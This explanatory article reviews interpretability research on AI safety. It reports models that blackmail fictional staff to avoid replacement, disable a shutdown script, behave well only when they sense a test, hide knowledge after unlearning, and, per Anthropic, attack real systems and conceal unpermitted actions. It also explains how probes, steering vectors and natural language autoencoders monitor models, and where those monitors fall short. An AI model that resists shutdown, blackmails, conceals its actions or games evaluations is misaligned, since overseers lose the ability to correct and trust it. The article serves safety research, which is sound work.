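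Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda gives "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user" as examples of the kind of prompt involved. The method takes the difference between the activations they produce, and subtracts a multiple of it while the model works:

v = a(test) − a(real user)

x′ = x − αv

Here x is an activation during the alignment test and α sets the strength of the edit. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple method, although the field had spent years developing them.

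Nanda, Smith and their co-authors acknowledge a possible confounder in this result. The vector v contains everything that differs between the two prompts, which might include differences related to good and bad behaviour as well as to testing. If so, the edit itself could have caused the misbehaviour, and an unedited Sonnet might never have acted that way. The authors don't think this happened, but consider it important to check.

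The 8% figure is harder to interpret because several other steering vectors completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it was being tested, yet did not lead it to blackmail anyone in the tests. Sonnet may still have recognised the tests without writing it down, or the vector that produced blackmail may have had some other effect. That vector also only partly suppressed evaluation awareness. The 8% is therefore good evidence that the original 0% could not be trusted, but a poor estimate of how often Sonnet would misbehave in real use.

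### Gemini and the shutdown script

In a demonstration by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, a model solves a series of easy maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warns that the computer will shut down when the model asks for the next problem. The model sometimes disables the shutdown script even when its instructions include "please let us shut you down".

This looked like self-preservation, which AI safety researchers have worried about for decades. Nanda thought it might be real, while his manager expected a dull explanation. Rajamanoharan read Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. He found reasoning that Gemini had been told to finish the problems and could not do so if the computer shut down. Sometimes he also found speculation about whether dealing with the script was the real task.

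The chain of thought supplied a hypothesis, and Rajamanoharan then tested it by changing the prompt. The two explanations predict different results:

| Added to the prompt | Prediction if Gemini is protecting itself | Prediction if Gemini is trying to finish the task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing shutdown matters more than finishing | It may still resist | It complies | It complied |
| Another model will finish the task | It may still resist | It complies | It complied |
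| After the task, we will delete and replace you; please allow it | It resists | It complies | It complied |

The last change is the most informative because it makes the threat to Gemini worse while removing the conflict with the task. The results strongly support the view that Gemini was confused by conflicting instructions. The team stopped there without using any methods that examine the model's internals, which Nanda called "slightly embarrassing for the fancy mech interp techniques".

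The explanation may not apply to every model. In follow-up work, Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even when the prompt gave shutdown priority. Nanda's team could not examine those models' internals. They speculate that training on code may make a model treat the script as another puzzle to solve, but have not tested this.

Rajamanoharan also ran a small check on a separate Anthropic experiment, in which models sometimes blackmailed staff at a fictional company to avoid being replaced. The model still blackmailed staff when he told it that it was human, and still recommended self-preservation when told it was advising another AI. So the behaviour did not depend on the model protecting itself. Nanda still considers it dangerous, but he sees it more as an accident than as evidence of a misaligned goal, and he thinks the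 two risks need different remedies.

### Keeping an unwanted cue out of training

Sometimes developers know that their training data will teach a model the wrong lesson but can't realistically fix the data. For example, a capable model might detect hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when they are present. If the hints appear in every example, "behave well" and "behave well when the hints are present" fit the data equally well.

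Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked on this problem in a MATS project that Nanda's team supervised. They chose a difficult proxy task in which every training example contained the unwanted cue and they could not change the data. After several failed attempts, they developed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT).

CAFT finds the directions in a model's activations that correspond to the unwanted concept and removes them during fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts an existing model. For one direction u of length 1, removing it from an activation x means computing

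x′ = x − (x · u)u

If x is (3, 4) and u is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The second number could have carried information about the cue, but it is now always zero, so training can't reward the model for using it at that point. The model has to fit the same examples another way.

The researchers used CAFT to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. Changing what a model learns is a more ambitious use of its internals than diagnosis. CAFT requires researchers to identify the unwanted concept and find most of its directions, or the model could pick up the cue through the directions they missed. Nanda's team expects that enough training pressure would break any such intervention, and wants researchers to compare these methods with simply improving the data.

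### Which sentences of the reasoning matter?

Most interpretability methods were designed to explain how a model produces one token, so they are hard to apply to models that reason at length before answering. A long answer involves thousands of tokens, each chosen partly at random and then fed back into the model. *Thought Anchors*, by Nanda's MATS scholars Paul Bogdan and Uzay Macar, describes experiments on the written reasoning itself.

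Suppose a model working on a maths problem writes, "Actually, I think what I just did might have been wrong." To find out whether that sentence mattered, the researchers keep the reasoning up to just before it and let the model continue from there 100 times. They do the same with the sentence included. The difference in how often the model reaches the right answer measures the sentence's importance:

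importance = P(correct | reasoning including the sentence) − P(correct | reasoning before it)

If the model gets 40 of 100 right without the sentence and 70 of 100 with it, the sentence raised the chance of success by about 30 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so 100 runs per condition are enough to identify the major steps but not small influences. Researchers can then study the important steps with other tools.

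An experiment like this is more informative than reading alone because a model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced its answer. In another study Nanda worked on, models sometimes contradicted themselves when researchers asked which of two elements had the larger atomic number, then asked again with the order reversed. The models' written reasoning supported each answer without mentioning the order. Nanda trusts written reasoning more on hard tasks, where a model needs to write down intermediate steps to succeed, although he expected this to last only another one to three years.

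### Probes as cheap monitors

Nanda considers linear probes closer to everyday use than any other method that examines a model's internals. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he finds boring but effective. Cost matters a great deal for a monitor that runs on every request, since an expensive one could double what Google spends to run Gemini. A probe adds very little to the cost because it reuses activations the model has already computed.

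Nanda suggests using probes as a first filter. If a probe sends only the most suspicious 1% of requests to a language model for careful examination, that second check costs about a hundredth as much. But filtering this way catches fewer attempts than running both monitors on every request. If the two monitors from earlier each independently miss 10% of attempts, a system that acts on either alarm catches 99%, while one that runs the second monitor only after the first raises an alarm catches 81%. Developers therefore need to set the probe to flag requests generously, even if many of those turn out to be harmless.

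The harmful-request test in which SAEs did badly is also the best evidence for probes. According to Nanda, a jailbreak often leaves the model's recognition of harm intact and only stops it from leading to a refusal. A probe can detect that recognition before the jailbreak takes effect. When his interviewer said that probes had detected harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time, Nanda warned that people would be too impressed by this. The probes had detected harm in users' requests, not in the model's own aims. The figure is also an AUROC score, so it does not mean that the probes caught 99.9% of harmful requests.

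It was also unclear how well probes would hold up in use, because people had spent years inventing ways around refusals but had been given little opportunity to attack probes. Nanda was encouraged by work from Hoagy Cunningham at Anthropic, which found that probes worked well on frontier models for detecting serious misuse, including help with bioweapons and cybercrime.

Detecting a model's own deception is harder because researchers need labelled examples, and a false statement may be a lie or an honest mistake. A probe trained on a mixture of the two could learn to detect something other than deception. The problem has become more pressing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved away from a long-term focus on full understanding, towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6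 to 18 months. One of the team's priorities is to use activations to catch misalignment that models don't express in words, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

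## How strong are the objections to giving up on full understanding?

Some critics doubt that interpretability will ever do much for safety, while others think Nanda gave up on full understanding too soon. Results from 2026 strengthen the second objection because they suggest that individual neurons are far easier to interpret than most researchers had believed. But nobody has used readable neurons to fully explain how a large model behaves, and in December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team made a shift similar to that of Nanda's team.

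### Too little value, or too little ambition?

In "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability" (August 2023), AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie started from Nanda's 2022 list of reasons for interpretability research and rejected most of them. He thought auditing a model for deception was out of reach and other safety work deserved priority. Such doubts were still common two years later. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that everyone in the field was used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

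Nanda now mostly agrees with Segerie about deception, since he no longer expects any tool to show that a model is honest. He still disagrees about the value of the field as a whole. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case supports him, because subtracting one direction from the model's activations showed that a test result should not have been trusted. Nanda says researchers could not have studied evaluation awareness this way a year earlier, when models were less capable, so Segerie judged the field before it had its best example. But Nanda also said that ambitious reverse-engineering, the kind of research Segerie was criticising, had been "basically fucking useless" in this case.

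Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to how Nanda's team chooses its projects. He thinks asking in advance how a project will have an impact, and whether it will do so within ten years, steers researchers away from important discoveries. Newton could hardly have said how mechanics would be useful before he had worked it out. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, so anyone who thinks incremental work can succeed should lean towards it.

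They disagreed largely about how much engineering-style work depends on luck. Ngo accepted that it might reduce the risk from AI, but only with luck, and he thought it could easily do harm too. He wanted more research that would let people know in advance whether a safety method would work. Shah didn't think they needed to know in advance, because monitoring a model's reasoning, for instance, could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could prove beforehand that it would. Who is right depends partly on how hard it is to align advanced AI, which neither could settle.

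Ngo also worried that practical projects would drift. For example, a project to stop models from acting differently when tested could become an effort to produce evidence that persuades politicians and company leaders. Proxy tasks carry a similar danger, because researchers can improve on the measure without getting closer to the goal. Nanda, Smith and their co-authors accept this, and propose that researchers regularly try to break their own proxies.

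Research on "unlearning", which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, shows how a proxy can fail. Researchers commonly measure success by how badly the model then does on questions about that knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a low score did not mean the model had forgotten. They found this partly by examining individual neurons, which suggests that a model's internals are a good place to look for a broken proxy. However, such checks catch only the failures that someone thinks to look for.

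"An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability", which Leo Gao of OpenAI published in December 2025, defends the original goal of full understanding. Gao points out that it can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is scheming, and that knowing the mechanism would make this much easier. He also expects future AI to look very different from today's models. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

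The Sonnet case supports Gao's objection, because with a fuller understanding of the model, the researchers might have known how often it would misbehave in real use. But Nanda does not deny that full understanding would be valuable. He doubts that researchers can achieve it in time, and only results can show whether he is wrong.

### Are neurons readable after all?

In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", Cammarata argues that researchers were mistaken to think superposition had made neurons too tangled to study directly, which was their reason for turning to SAEs. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only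 about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata thinks that most neurons with apparently unrelated jobs grew into them step by step. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination would look arbitrary to anyone who saw only the finished neuron. He also re-examined a circuit that he and Olah had found in an image network in 2019, which seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs. He now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature, so the network was not storing it there. He acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how researchers treat weak activations and what they count as one job.

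A month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported the measurements behind Goodfire's argument. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, known as experts. The model's performance depends mostly on a small share of strong activations, since setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised its loss by only 2.9%.

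AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using only a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because passages on similar subjects would be harder to tell apart. In a more demanding test, the researchers deleted a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons really do have several unrelated functions.

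The basic finding has support beyond Goodfire's work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAEs do, and had used those neurons to trace circuits.

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model, however. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post, extended the test to 23 open models. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

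| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a near-complete explanation of one token from that model would involve about 286,000 neurons. The post also gives a recalculated figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had left alone one expert that every token passes through. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

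In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons do as well as what activates them. A neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and updates. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, password-cracking software and the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, referring to the tool John the Ripper in one and the author of the fourth Gospel in the other. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention "John".

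In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts in different contexts, since they counted only concepts that occurred together. They also studied the problem Nanda's team could not solve in *Fact Finding*, that models spread facts across many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This is more than Nanda's team could find in 2023, but it does not explain how the neurons' contributions combine so that one name leads to basketball and a similar one to baseball.

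Readable neurons would not make the residual stream readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons even if superposition occurs elsewhere in the model. Researchers often use probes and steering vectors on the residual stream, so the neuron studies would not replace those tools.

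IBTimes UK reported that Nanda was not convinced by Cammarata's essay. Some of his published reasons for pessimism would apply even if every neuron had a good label, because self-repair and the long tail of small influences would still make a complete account difficult. He judges methods by whether they help with a task, and by that standard Shone and Dunlap's results are mixed. Neurons selected without training a classifier generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. For detection, neurons therefore have the same weakness as SAEs, although they don't require additional training.

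The neuron work does give Ngo a good example. Cammarata reached his conclusion after many months of studying neurons and circuits, against what most of the field believed. If he had checked for success on a practical task every two weeks, as Nanda's team aims to do, he might well have given up.

### Models that reason without writing it down

Anthropic's team had long pursued the full understanding that Nanda gave up on, so its change of priorities in December 2026 is some evidence that he was right. Lindsey gives several reasons for the change, including that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find out why, investigators often need to know what the model was thinking at the time.

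Lindsey also warns that written reasoning may become a worse guide to what models are thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

This weakens one of the first tools Nanda's team normally tries. In the Gemini shutdown case, Rajamanoharan got his hypothesis by reading what the model had written. If Gemini had not written out its reasoning, he would have had to guess, although he could still have tested the guess by changing the prompt. Nanda had expected written reasoning to become less reliable. Researchers can still follow his rule of trying simple methods first, but they will answer fewer questions by reading the reasoning and will more often need to look at activations.

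The two teams still differ. Anthropic's priorities still include basic research on how models think and generalise from their training, and Lindsey describes new ways of studying a model at different levels of abstraction. Anthropic has made full understanding a lower priority, but it has not concluded that a deeper understanding is out of reach.

### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), one of the newer methods for reading activations, translates an activation into a few paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Two of them, Subhash Kantamneni and Paul Bogdan, had worked with Nanda on earlier studies.

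An NLA resembles an SAE that uses English text in place of a list of latents. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces its own estimate of the activation, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

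FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of ĥ) / (mean squared distance of h from the average activation)

The score is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries written by Claude, which brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable. The researchers rely on the summaries, and on a penalty for straying too far from them, to keep the text in ordinary English.

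NLAs can reveal things nobody thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

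They can also detect evaluation awareness that a model does not put into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of it in 16% of cases in a destructive-coding test where Claude never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if even one description referred to an evaluation. Under that rule, a false alarm on one token in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests false alarms were rarer than that.

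Nobody can observe what Claude believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when it should. It generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. They use the percentages to compare tests, not to estimate how often Claude knew it was being tested. On one blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than Claude had openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer.

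The researchers also gave an AI auditor the hidden-goal exercise that Nanda's team had praised, but did not let it search the training data. According to Anthropic, the auditor found the model's hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA helped a lot, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

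The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions include made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Training does not reliably discourage this, because a wrong detail from the right period can still help the reconstructor. In the researchers' tests, deleting false claims from descriptions hurt reconstruction more when the claims were related to the text than when they were irrelevant. People can check claims about the text against the text, but they have no similar check for claims about what the model was thinking.

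Two papers from October 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, criticise natural language autoencoders because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without being a good account of what it represents. The first paper cites a similar system by Chalnev. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

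Linear probes also take far less compute than NLAs. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so reading a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens. That is too much for routine monitoring, but researchers could use an NLA to investigate the few cases that a probe has flagged.

NLAs make the choice between full understanding and simple tools less clear-cut. They are neither simple nor mechanistic, since they don't reveal the algorithm a model uses and the verbaliser is itself a network that nobody fully understands. Yet they beat the alternatives on a practical task, which is Nanda's test, and they can find problems without being told what to look for, which was much of the appeal of SAEs. But they may miss some problems that more mechanistic methods would not. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to put that trigger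 into words, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether an NLA would find it.
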